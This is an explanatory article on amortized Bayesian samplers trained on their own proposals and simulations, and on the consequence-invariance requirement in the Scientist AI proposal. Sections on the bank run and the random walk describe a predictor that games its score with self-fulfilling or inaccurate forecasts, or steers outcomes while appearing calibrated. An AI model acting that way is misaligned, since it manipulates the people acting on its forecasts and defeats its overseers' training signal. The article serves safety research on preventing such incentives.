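# Self-sampled training in amortized Bayesian inference and whether targets stay fixed

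## What is an amortized posterior sampler, and what is self-sampled training?

An amortized posterior sampler is a neural network that draws hypotheses at random, with probabilities close to those that Bayesian inference assigns them given some data. After one long training run, each draw takes only a quick pass through the network. Statisticians use such networks to estimate the parameters of scientific models, and machine-learning researchers use them to sample molecules, causal diagrams and chains of reasoning. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) includes one in Scientist AI, a proposed system that would make predictions without pursuing goals. The sampler selects the few unobserved statements worth weighing for a query, because averaging over all of them is intractable.

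Ideally the network would learn from examples drawn from the right distribution, but these are usually unavailable. So it learns largely from hypotheses that it proposes itself or that come from the statistical model it is paired with. This is self-sampled training, and it raises the question of whether the network's own output can influence what it is trained to output.

### The posterior and its normalizing constant

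Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis x before seeing the data, and a likelihood, the probability of the data if x were true. Their product is the unnormalized posterior, R(x). The sum of R(x) over all hypotheses is the normalizing constant, Z. The posterior, p(x) = R(x)/Z, is the probability of x given the data.

Suppose a pump has stopped, and an engineer has a log of sensor readings and three candidate explanations.

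| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the readings | R (product × 100) | Posterior, R/Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blocked filter | 0.2 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.6 |
| B: worn motor | 0.3 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C: power fault | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 |

The power fault was the most probable cause under the prior and is now the least probable under the posterior. The factor of 100 only clears the decimals. Multiplying every R by the same number also multiplies Z by that number, so the posterior doesn't change. Here Z is 10, which we found with one addition.

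The addition becomes infeasible when hypotheses are built out of parts. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024) works with directed acyclic graphs, which show which variables depend directly on which others and contain no loops. There are 25 such graphs on three variables, 29,281 on five, and about 4 × 10^18 on ten. The exponent grows with the square of the number of variables. For many standard models, a computer can score any single graph quickly, but there are too many graphs to score them all. Programs are no easier, because they have no natural maximum length.

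The same problem arises with text. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a story with a gap. It opens with "The cat was hungry" and ends with "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry." One hypothesis about the middle is "She ate a mouse." R is the probability of the three sentences in a row, which a language model can compute directly. Z is the sum of this probability over every string that could fill the gap. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens alone.

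Sometimes R is only loosely Bayesian. In *GFlowPO* (2026), the hypotheses are instructions for a language model, and R multiplies a prior over instructions by the number of training questions the model answers correctly with that instruction, plus a small constant. A count of correct answers is not really a likelihood, but the computational problem is the same, since R is easy to compute for any instruction and Z is intractable.

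### A fresh search or a trained network

The standard way to avoid computing Z is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk over hypotheses. In its best-known version, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, each step proposes a move from the current hypothesis x to another, x′. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the walk accepts the move with probability R(x′)/R(x), or always when that ratio exceeds 1. Z isn't needed because it would divide both R(x′) and R(x) and so cancel. In the pump example, the walk accepts a proposed move from A to C one time in six and always accepts a move from C to A. Over a long walk, it spends 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its steps on the three explanations.

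The walk has to be long, though. Deleu explains that convergence is slow when the posterior has several peaks separated by wide stretches of low probability and the proposals reach only near neighbours. Each walk also works for only one set of data. New readings from the pump change R, so the walk has to start again from scratch.

An amortized sampler takes the data as an input, so one network can be used for many datasets. The word comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means writing it off gradually. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) gives the example of a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each needing its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide. An amortized sampler avoids running a separate search for each measurement.

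Amortization saves time only when there are enough datasets to make up for the training. In *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026), training took about 12 hours on a desktop graphics card. Each posterior then took about 4 seconds, compared with about 35 minutes using Stan, a widely used MCMC program, so amortization becomes faster overall at around the 21st dataset. In *From Mice to Trains* (2026), which fits models to graphs, training took 39 minutes and sampling for 500 test graphs took 0.92 seconds in all, but MCMC needed only 33 minutes for the same 500. Amortization would save time there only beyond about 600 graphs, so someone who had 500 and expected no more could just as well have used MCMC.

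The network is also an approximation. In the multilevel example, its estimates mostly agreed with Stan's, but were slightly too low for two of the parameters. Statisticians call this kind of error the amortization gap, and it can come from too little training or from a network that isn't flexible enough. A trained network also can't handle queries of a new shape. In an example from *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a network trained on reaction times from an experiment with three conditions cannot take data from an experiment with four.

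### Where the training points come from

If we already had draws from the posterior, we could use ordinary supervised learning to train the network to assign them higher probability. This would work for a toy task that Hu and colleagues describe, in which a language model learns to produce whole numbers uniformly at random, because examples are easy to generate. For the cat story, nobody can generate correct middles in the correct proportions, since that is the problem the sampler is meant to solve.

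The sampler itself can supply the points. It proposes a hypothesis, a program computes R for that hypothesis, and training compares the sampler's probability with what R implies. Hu and colleagues mix proposals from the current sampler, proposals from a "tempered" copy whose probabilities are flatter or sharper, and old proposals stored in a replay buffer.

The statistical model can also supply points. A program draws a hypothesis from the prior and then simulates data as if that hypothesis were true. The hypothesis is an exact posterior draw for those data, because the probability that it was the one that produced them is its posterior probability. *From Mice to Trains* trained on 480,000 datasets simulated in roughly this way. Because these draws are for simulated data, the network has to generalize from them to the pump's real log.

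Training points can also come from search procedures. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) lists several, including Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out branching sequences of choices, and random exploration among finished objects. These can find points that the sampler would seldom propose. Self-sampled training uses old or new points from the sampler and points from its model. In practice, a training run often mixes these with points found by search.

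### Targets and visits

Wherever the points come from, training needs a loss, which is a number that measures error. Each update changes the network's parameters to lower the loss. A simple loss for the pump is the average squared difference between log q(x) and log p(x) over the points that training visits, where q(x) is the probability that the sampler proposes x.

That average depends on two separate things, the target values and the visitation distribution. The target value at a point is the number, or in some methods the whole distribution, that the loss pushes the sampler towards there. Here the targets are 0.6 at A, 0.3 at B and 0.1 at C. The visitation distribution, μ, is how often each point comes up in training.

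Suppose an untrained sampler gives each explanation probability 1/3. With natural logarithms, its squared errors are 0.35 at A, 0.01 at B and 1.45 at C. If training visits all three equally, the loss is 0.60. If 90 per cent of the visits go to B and 5 per cent to each of the others, the loss is 0.10, even though neither the sampler nor the targets have changed. A low loss is therefore weak evidence of a good sampler unless one also knows how often training visited each explanation.

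If the loss is exactly zero, however, q equals the posterior for any μ that gives every hypothesis some weight. Hu and colleagues rely on this when they mix their sources. Reaching zero loss requires a network flexible enough to match every target at once.

Training is on-policy when its points come from the sampler's current proposals, so that μ equals q, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else. Training from a replay buffer is off-policy, even though earlier versions of the sampler proposed everything in it. Some losses require on-policy training. *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024) contrasts an objective whose gradient needs draws from the current sampler with trajectory balance, a loss that works with draws from any distribution and includes a learned estimate of Z. Trajectory balance is a standard loss for generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which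 build an object piece by piece and, when training succeeds, produce each finished object with probability proportional to its R.

### Two ways to measure the mismatch

The usual measure of the distance between a sampler q and a posterior p is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Reverse KL averages log(q/p) over the sampler's own draws, while forward KL averages log(p/q) over draws from the posterior.

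reverse KL = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

forward KL = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

For the pump and the untrained sampler, with 1/3 on each explanation, the sums come out as follows.

| | q | p | Term in reverse KL | Term in forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.6 | −0.196 | 0.353 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.035 | −0.032 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.401 | −0.120 |
| Total | | | 0.241 | 0.201 |

The totals are close, but nearly all of the reverse KL comes from C, which the sampler proposes too often, while the forward KL comes from A, which it proposes too rarely. For scale, Hu and colleagues measured a divergence of 3.37 on the random-number task before they fine-tuned their language model and less than 0.0001 afterwards.

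Computing reverse KL takes only the sampler's draws and R. Averaging log q(x) − log R(x) over the three explanations gives −2.062, and adding log Z (2.303) gives the reverse KL of 0.241. Log Z is the same for every sampler, so training can leave it out and still reduce reverse KL. Computing forward KL requires posterior draws, so methods that minimize it tend to learn from simulated pairs.

Either divergence is zero only when q and p agree everywhere. A capacity-limited sampler, one whose architecture cannot represent the posterior exactly, cannot reach zero, and Zammit-Mangion and colleagues note that its best approximation then depends on which direction of the divergence is minimized.

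### Three separate questions

The complaint that a sampler "trains on its own outputs" can mean quite different things, and the answers need not agree.

In the pump example, the loss pushes the sampler q towards R(x)/Z at each point x. Neither R nor Z depends on q, because the prior and the likelihood come from outside the sampler. Proposing the power fault ten thousand times therefore does not make it a better explanation of the readings. If R came from a model that was still learning, or if the loss used a running estimate of Z, the target used in the loss could shift during training, and one would have to check what caused the shift.

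The sampler's output affects how often training visits a given point. Raykov and Veiga (2026) point out in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* that regions to which the current sampler gives negligible probability contribute little training signal, even when R is high there. A correct target has no effect if training never compares the sampler with it. Coverage is the degree to which training visits the points where the sampler and posterior disagree.

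Does the update take account of the sampler's influence on the visits? In on-policy training the same parameters set both q and μ, so there are two ways to lower the average loss. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, separate them by writing out the full gradient, with L for the loss at a point, Q for the sampling distribution and E for an average over draws from Q:

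gradient of E[L] = E[gradient of L] + E[L × gradient of log Q]

The term E[gradient of L] corrects errors at the sampled points. The other term, called the score term, shifts sampling towards points where the error is already small. Standard GFlowNet training omits the score term by using a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity, here the sampling distribution, as constant when computing the update. In the pump example, gradient descent using only the score term would raise the untrained sampler's probability of B more than that of A, because B has the smallest error, even though B's probability is already above its target and A's is far below.

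## What does it mean for a target not to depend on the predictor's consequences?

The pump had already stopped when the engineer asked why, so no proposed explanation could change the true one. A forecast, however, may affect the event it predicts, because people may act on it. If training scores a predictor on what happens next, its score can rise because its forecasts get more accurate or because they make the world easier to forecast. Bengio and colleagues introduce consequence-invariance to keep the effects of forecasts on the world from influencing training.

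Machine-learning researchers call forecasts that affect their own outcomes performative predictions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast that a route will be the fastest, which becomes false once enough drivers hear it. Self-fulfilling forecasts are more worrying than self-defeating ones like this.

### A bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes the probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

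f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 come exactly true, because the product is then zero. Such forecasts are called fixed points.

Suppose training scores the AI by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecast gets the best average score under this rule when forecasts don't influence the outcome, but not in this case, where they do.

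| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.325 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.325 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.252 |

Forecasts of a 10 or 90 per cent chance of a bank run are equally accurate and score equally well, although depositors would care which one was made. A forecast of about 97 per cent scores best, even though it is inaccurate, because it makes a run so likely that little uncertainty remains.

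The problem extends beyond this contrived formula. For any scoring rule under which honest forecasts score strictly best in expectation when forecasts don't affect outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world that has exactly one fixed point but where another forecast scores better. They also show that, under fairly mild smoothness assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the range.

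These results concern a predictor that fully exploits its influence. Several common training procedures treat the outcomes as given at each step and end up at or near fixed points instead. Relying on this would be unwise. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and warns that changing the algorithm or training regime can reveal it.

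A prediction can influence its target even if the machine learns nothing. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), 201 people played a game five times against what they were told was a predictive AI. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. In fact, the "AI" always predicted one box in half the conditions and two boxes in the other half. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, because players facing the two-box prediction increasingly took both boxes. Players saw the result of each round, so some of this rise may have come from their learning that Box B was empty.

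Nobody had selected those predictions for their effects. If the experimenters had then kept whichever policy proved more accurate, the predictions' effect on the players would have influenced which policy they kept. Bengio and colleagues want to exclude that kind of selection.

### One dataset and one right answer

The predictor Q takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), the probability that y is true given x. Its target is the posterior P_n, given a prior P_0 and a dataset D_n of n records. The records stay fixed throughout a training run. If a published forecast affects something and somebody records the result, that record can enter only a larger dataset, which is used for a new run.

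Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that is zero when Q equals P_n and positive for every other predictor. The posterior is then the unique minimizer. There is no tie of the kind that the bank's depositors faced, provided the context has positive probability under the prior and the data. (If it has zero probability, the posterior is undefined and any answer would do.)

A question with three self-fulfilling answers can still have a unique posterior, because the published forecast is itself a variable in the model. The posterior probability of a run is an average over the forecasts that might be published. If the prior treats every forecast from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the formula for f is known, that probability is 49 per cent. This figure isn't much use to the newspaper, since publishing it would change the risk to 46 per cent.

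It is more useful to ask what would happen if the newspaper published a particular number. Bengio and colleagues write this as a query containing do(Q̃ = q), where Q̃ is the deployed forecast and "do" means setting it from outside. Observing a forecast of 97 per cent would suggest that the predictor had seen bad news about the bank. Setting the forecast from outside gives no such evidence, so it may change beliefs about the future but not about the past. For each q there is again one correct answer, f(q). The predictor learns the whole function f, and no training signal may pass back through the deployed forecast.

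They also ban any signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. The ban covers the objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved version of the network to keep. It applies to real, predicted and desired consequences, so a designer can't reward good outcomes in a simulation either.

Training may still teach the predictor to forecast the consequences of publishing a forecast. If Q predicts that publishing a forecast of 97 per cent would lead to a 50 per cent chance of a run, and the target is 94 per cent, the objective can penalize Q for the difference, but it cannot reward Q for preventing the run.

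### Somebody still has to choose

The newspaper must publish something, and the predictor's curve doesn't say what. Bengio and colleagues leave this to the Scaffold, the ordinary program code around the predictor. The Scaffold looks for a forecast q that remains correct after publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

For the bank, it would find fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. It then has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm, which would favour 0.1. If no fixed point exists, it can publish the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the equation.

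So the design moves the choice between a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of a bank run, which still has to be made, out of the trained network and into code that someone can read. That seems an improvement, but the safety of the code needs its own argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit behind Scientist AI, limits the safety case to hidden goals in the predictor and excludes larger agentic systems built on it.

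Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes reporting a set of probabilities so that the system doesn't have to choose between self-fulfilling answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each prove correct if given. The reported set must contain exactly the values that could result if people adopted any part of it, including the value that would result from no answer. His construction always has a smallest such set, which the system reports.

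In his numerical version, the startup has a 40 per cent chance of success if the founder gets no answer. The smallest set then includes 0.1 but leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling value runs from 0.1 to 0.9. It favours none of the three possibilities, but the founder learns very little from it. Designers would still have to choose between the two rules, though they could do so before anyone asked a question.

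### Relabelling the future

Banning certain signals constrains the training code. Bengio and colleagues also want the training to have a mathematical property, which they derive from symmetry.

They divide the variables in the model into past and future. The past contains the dataset, everything that might have caused it, and the question of which causal model is correct. The future contains everything else, including the deployed forecasts. A consequence shuffle, σ, is a reversible relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. For example, if a fair coin will be tossed tomorrow, σ could swap heads and tails, along with everything that follows from each.

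Write σy for what the statement y becomes after relabelling, and σQ for the predictor that answers each query as Q answers the relabelled one. Consequence-invariance then has three versions:

- for a predictor, Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x);
- for an objective, J(σQ) = J(Q);
- for a training process, ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}), where ν gives the probability that one step turns the earlier predictor into the later one.

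Each must hold for every σ. The posterior passes, and the proof is short:

P_n(σy | σx) = P_0(σy and σx and D_n) / P_0(σx and D_n)

= P_0(y and x and D_n) / P_0(x and D_n) = P_n(y | x)

Relabelling doesn't change the dataset, because the dataset is in the past. The first fraction's numerator is therefore the probability of the relabelled version of "y and x and D_n", which equals the probability of the original event. The same is true of the denominator.

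This is a fairly weak property, since even a predictor that outputs 0.5 for every query has it. A newly initialized network will almost certainly lack it, though, because its random errors won't respect the symmetries. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance of the objective and the training process, but not of every predictor produced during training.

Rewarding consequences breaks the property. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but deploying the first makes heads more likely and deploying the second makes tails more likely by the same amount. An objective that rewards heads scores the first predictor higher. If the labels are swapped, each predictor promotes the opposite result, so the ranking should reverse. An invariant objective would leave both scores unchanged, so it can't reward heads. Bengio and colleagues offer this kind of argument for a standard class of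 violations, but they leave the exact relation between the ban and the formal invariance for future work. They also concede that the invariance is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

A bigger limitation is that interesting outcomes are rarely symmetric. "Run" and "no run" have different causes, effects and probabilities, so one generally can't swap them throughout a model. The definition relies instead on relabelling the random noise that determines whatever the past does not. The cases this rules out are much easier to see in a toy world than in a bank.

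They do suggest one way to build an objective that obeys the ban:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Here sg is a stop-gradient applied to the beliefs about the past. The past term fits explanations to the data, and the future term trains forecasts that follow from those explanations. Suppose the network assigns probability to two theories of how depositors behave, and one of them makes future queries easier to answer. Without the stop-gradient, an update could lower the total loss by shifting belief towards that theory. The stop-gradient prevents this, so errors on future queries can change only the forecasts. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that the stop-gradient is enough for the formal invariance.

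### A walk that follows its forecasts

Their worked example is a random walk on the integers that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each time. Before each step, the system publishes a probability that the step will go right. The actual probability of going right equals the published one, limited to the range from 1/4 to 3/4.

Every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling, so accuracy cannot distinguish between them. A predictor could forecast 3/4 whenever the walk is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Each forecast would be perfectly calibrated, and the walk would take 20 steps on average to reach 10 and then hover around it. Scoring on outcomes would make matters worse, because a forecast of 3/4 earns an average log score of −0.562, compared with −0.693 for an even forecast. This would reward the predictor for pushing the walk as hard as possible. Since 1/4 earns the same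 score as 3/4, the predictor could still choose the direction of each push to steer the walk toward any target.

Now reflect the whole future, swapping left and right, flipping the noise and replacing each deployed forecast q with 1 − q. This preserves the prior if the prior treats all deployed forecasts as equally likely, which Bengio and colleagues assume. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

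Q(right | z) + Q(right | −z) = 1

at every position z. The table gives the forecasts of three predictors, all of them perfectly accurate once deployed.

| Position | Steers to 10 | Steers to 0 | Steers to 10 or −10, whichever side it is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| −5 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 15 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The predictor that steers to 10 violates invariance because its forecasts at 5 and −5 add up to 1.5. Invariance therefore rules out this sort of steering, which an accuracy requirement alone would allow.

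The other two pass. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry doesn't protect against a target that it leaves in place, such as 0. The same is true of the pair 10 and −10, because reflection only swaps the two. A predictor could therefore drive the walk away from the centre and still be invariant, as long as it didn't favour either side.

They also state, as a limitation, that the strength of the protection depends on how many symmetries map the target to distinct alternatives that the query language can describe. They don't analyse how many a realistic model would have. More symmetry helps. In a variant where the walk goes round a circle and starts from a uniformly random position, every rotation is an allowed relabelling, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular position.

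Neutrality also depends on the prior, because invariance guarantees it only with respect to what is symmetric under the prior. If it were certain under the prior that the forecasts steering to 10 would be deployed, those forecasts would be the correct posterior and would pass the test.

### What changed since 2025

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the Scientist AI programme, already included the idea of symmetry. It describes a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. It also calls for a static dataset, an objective isolated from the real world and a unique correct answer to each query. But it gives no formal test for the symmetry, and its isolation requirement is looser than the 2026 ban, which explicitly covers the selection of saved networks.

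The two versions also handle self-fulfilling forecasts differently. The main suggestion in 2025 was to ask counterfactual questions, such as how likely a bank run would be if nobody saw the answer. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, since the person asking does see the answer. For example, if the risk would be 40 per cent with no forecast, it falls to 35.5 when the newspaper publishes 40. Publishing 35.5 lowers it again, and further corrections bring it down towards 10. The 2026 version can predict each of these effects, so it needs a Scaffold to choose among the results.

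### How outputs get back into training

A predictor's outputs can affect its training by changing the world, the dataset, or the points at which training evaluates a fixed function.

In the bank run example, a forecast affects its own target by changing how people behave. The newspaper publishes the 97 per cent forecast, depositors panic, and training rewards the predictor for being right. The ban on training signals that depend on a forecast's consequences removes this feedback, and treating deployed forecasts as interventions keeps gradients from flowing back through them. Forecasts can still cause bank runs, but LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that if the training signal never depends on downstream effects, it gives the predictor no incentive to alter a forecast to achieve them.

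The predictor's consequences could also reach the target through the dataset. If reports of the panic entered D_n during training, the posterior would change, and the predictor would have influenced its own target. Holding D_n fixed prevents this. The framework also excludes causal models in which the current predictor's deployed forecasts cause records in its own dataset. An earlier predictor may still have shaped the records used in a later run, so the later target is independent of the predictor in training but not of its predecessors. Bengio and colleagues accept such records as ordinary evidence, but they bar deployment outcomes from influencing which future predictors are selected.

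Neither measure determines which queries training checks. No computer can check Q against P_n on every query, so training has to sample, and in this programme learned models help choose the samples. The 2025 statement proposes training the inference network on examples generated by the world model. The 2026 design also uses its amortized sampler, the Explainer, during training. Proposing a hypothesis doesn't publish anything or add to D_n, so it breaks neither rule, but it does affect which errors training can find.

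In the pump example, suppose the sampler has stopped proposing the blocked filter and gives the worn motor 75 per cent and the power fault 25. Their R values are 3 and 1, so the ratio between them is right. If training uses only the sampler's own proposals and estimates Z as it goes, it can settle on Z = 4 with a loss of exactly zero. The true Z is 10, and the blocked filter, with R = 6, is still the most probable explanation. The posterior is therefore no longer the only predictor with zero loss. Self-sampling has undermined the requirement of a unique minimizer, even though R hasn't changed and no outside consequence has entered the training signal.

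Formal invariance may not rule this out either. One sampler might happen to propose futures in which tomorrow's coin lands heads, and so get more training on those, while a mirror-image sampler gets more training on tails. An update rule can treat both samplers alike, as the definition requires, and still leave each one lopsided. Bengio and colleagues separately require a symmetric distribution of training queries, with enough weight on safety-relevant ones, as part of their argument for bounding the chance of a dangerous predictor.

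## When does training on a model's own simulations change the answer?

In the pump example, a program computed R for every explanation the sampler proposed, so lopsided proposals could leave out the blocked filter but couldn't change its R. Many amortized samplers train without R because, for many scientific models, the likelihood is too hard to compute even for a single hypothesis. They learn from simulated pairs of hypotheses and data, and their only evidence about the posterior is how often each hypothesis appears with each kind of data. If the simulations use hypotheses in the wrong proportions, the sampler learns the wrong posterior, and longer training doesn't correct it.

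### Wake and sleep

In *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*, Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995) trained networks partly on their own simulations to find structure in unlabelled images. The networks have generative connections, which run down from hidden units representing causes to the pixels of an image, and recognition connections, which run up from the pixels to a guess about the causes. Every unit switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the units feeding into it. In Bayesian terms, the hidden units' state is the hypothesis, the image is the data, the generative network supplies the prior and the likelihood, and the recognition network is an amortized sampler.

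Training alternates between two phases. In the wake phase, the recognition connections turn a real image into a hidden state, and an update makes the generative connections more likely to reproduce the image from that state. In the sleep phase, the recognition connections are off, and the generative network draws a hidden state from the top down to produce an invented image that Hinton and colleagues call a fantasy. The update then raises the log probability that the recognition network gives to the hidden state that produced the fantasy.

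The sleep phase thus gets correct labels without extra work and without computing Z. On a toy problem with 4 × 4 images of bars, the final divergence between the sampler and the model's posterior was only 0.08 bits. For handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained one network per digit and classified each new image by which network gave it the shortest description. They got 4.8 per cent wrong, compared with 6.7 per cent for nearest-neighbour matching and 5.6 per cent at best for a network trained with labels. They also note a drawback: early in training, the fantasies look quite unlike the real images the recognition network will have to work on.

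Deleu adds that the wake phase changes the model to reduce reverse KL, while the sleep phase changes the sampler to reduce forward KL, and that alternating between them is not guaranteed to reach a maximum of the likelihood. This difficulty arises because the model and the sampler are learned together. If the generative network stays fixed, the sleep phase is ordinary supervised learning, and its solution can be derived in a few lines.

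### What the sleep phase learns

Write π(x) for the prior, ℓ(d | x) for the likelihood of data d, and q(x | d) for the sampler. Suppose the simulations draw their hypotheses from some distribution g(x), called the proposal, which may or may not be the prior. The average loss is

loss = − Σ_d Σ_x g(x) ℓ(d | x) log q(x | d)

For any one dataset d, the inner sum gives each −log q(x | d) a weight of g(x) ℓ(d | x). Dividing those weights by their total turns them into probabilities, and the inner sum then equals a constant plus a multiple of the forward KL from those probabilities to q. The loss is therefore smallest when q matches them:

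q*(x | d) = g(x) ℓ(d | x) / Σ_x′ g(x′) ℓ(d | x′)

This is the posterior that would result from using g as the prior, so it matches the intended posterior when g is the actual prior. Papamakarios and Murray (2016) proved this in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation* for a network flexible enough to represent the answer, in the limit of unlimited simulations.

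Suppose a valve is equally likely to be intact or leaking. A pressure alarm goes off on 20 per cent of days if the valve is intact and on 60 per cent if it leaks. The alarm has gone off today. A sampler can use 1,000 simulated days to learn what to conclude about the valve.

| Hypotheses drawn from | Days simulated (intact / leaking) | Alarms (intact / leaking) | Learned answer after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
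| Prior, 0.5 / 0.5 | 500 / 500 | 100 / 300 | 0.25 / 0.75 |
| Proposal, 0.9 / 0.1 | 900 / 100 | 180 / 60 | 0.75 / 0.25 |

Each simulated day in the second row is as realistic as any in the first, because the simulator used the right alarm rate for each valve. Even so, the sampler ends up with the reverse of the true posterior.

Changing how often each dataset appears does not change the answer if the network is flexible enough to fit every dataset. If we copy every pair with an alarm ten times, the counts in the first row become 1,000 and 3,000, and the answer is still 0.25 and 0.75. A factor that depends only on d multiplies the whole inner sum, so the minimizer stays the same. In *Flexible statistical inference for mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Lueckmann and colleagues (2017) describe an option to give extra weight to simulations whose data resemble the real observations, although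 they assumed that their own network was flexible enough not to need it. If a network were too small to fit every dataset, the extra weight would affect which ones it fits well.

In this kind of training, the mix of datasets is part of the visitation distribution, but the mix of hypotheses for a given dataset is the target. In the pump example, by contrast, the squared loss on log q had a target fixed by R at each explanation, so the mix of explanations affected only how often each was visited.

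In the sleep phase with a fixed generative model, the recognition network's outputs can't change its training target, because the recognition network has no influence over which hypotheses the generative network draws.

### One alarm counted three times

People depart from the prior because simulations can take a lot of computation and most of those drawn from the prior produce data nothing like what was observed. On a toy problem with one unknown number, Papamakarios and Murray used 800 simulations to find a good proposal and 1,000 to train with it, and learned a posterior similarly good to the one they got from 10,000 simulations drawn from the prior. On a linear regression problem, their sequential method needed less than a tenth as much simulation as training on the prior, and was more accurate. However, the resulting network is accurate only near the actual observation, which gives up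 much of the benefit of amortization.

*Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes the sampler's own current answer as a common choice of proposal, and explains that the loss must then correct for that choice. The valve example below shows what happens without a correction.

| Round | Proposal (intact / leaking) | Learned answer |
|---|---|---|
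| 1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.04 / 0.96 |

Each round multiplies the odds of a leak by three, because it applies the likelihood of the same alarm again. After n rounds the answer is proportional to π(x) ℓ(d | x)ⁿ. The answer after three rounds would be right if the alarm had gone off on three independent days. With more rounds, the probability concentrates on whichever hypothesis has the highest likelihood, even if the prior made it very improbable.

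Continuous quantities behave the same way. With a flat prior and a bell-shaped likelihood, the error bar after n rounds is too narrow by a factor of √n, so after 25 rounds it would be a fifth of its correct width. Lyu, Alvey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dynamic SBI* that using the current network as its own proposal creates a feedback loop that would formally shrink the learned distribution to a point.

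In this example, the sampler's outputs change its next target even though the dataset, prior and likelihood stay fixed and nobody acts on any forecast. So defining the posterior independently of the sampler isn't enough to keep the target fixed. The loss must also have that posterior as its minimizer, which Bengio and colleagues require of their training objective but the uncorrected loop doesn't ensure.

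### Undoing the proposal

Statisticians call the corrected versions of this loop sequential neural posterior estimation, or SNPE. Papamakarios and Murray let the network learn the wrong posterior, then correct it by multiplying by π(x)/g(x) and rescaling. In the second row of the valve simulations, 0.75 × 0.5/0.9 is 0.417 and 0.25 × 0.5/0.1 is 1.25, which rescale to 0.25 and 0.75. If every round ends with this correction, the loop stays at the true posterior.

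For continuous hypotheses, the division needs formulas that are easy to divide, so Papamakarios and Murray used a Gaussian proposal and a prior that was either Gaussian or uniform. A single Gaussian can't follow a posterior with several separate peaks. The division can also magnify small errors. With a flat prior and one unknown, the corrected variance is 1/(1/s − 1/s₀), where s is the variance that the network learned and s₀ is the proposal's. If s₀ is 1, the corrected variance is 4 when s is 0.8 and 9 when s is 0.9. If the network overestimates s as 1.1, the result is −11, which is impossible for a variance. Papamakarios and Murray say that this rarely happened to them and that it indicates badly chosen settings.

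Lueckmann and colleagues instead weight each simulated pair in the loss by the ratio π(x)/g(x). A pair with an intact valve gets a weight of 0.56, and a pair with a leaking valve gets a weight of 5. The 180 alarms with an intact valve then count as 100, and the 60 with a leaking valve count as 300, so the network learns the posterior directly, and the proposal can have any shape. The drawback is that a few heavily weighted pairs dominate the updates and make them noisy. By the usual measure, the 240 alarms have an effective sample size of only about 103. The ratio can be far more extreme when there are many unknowns.

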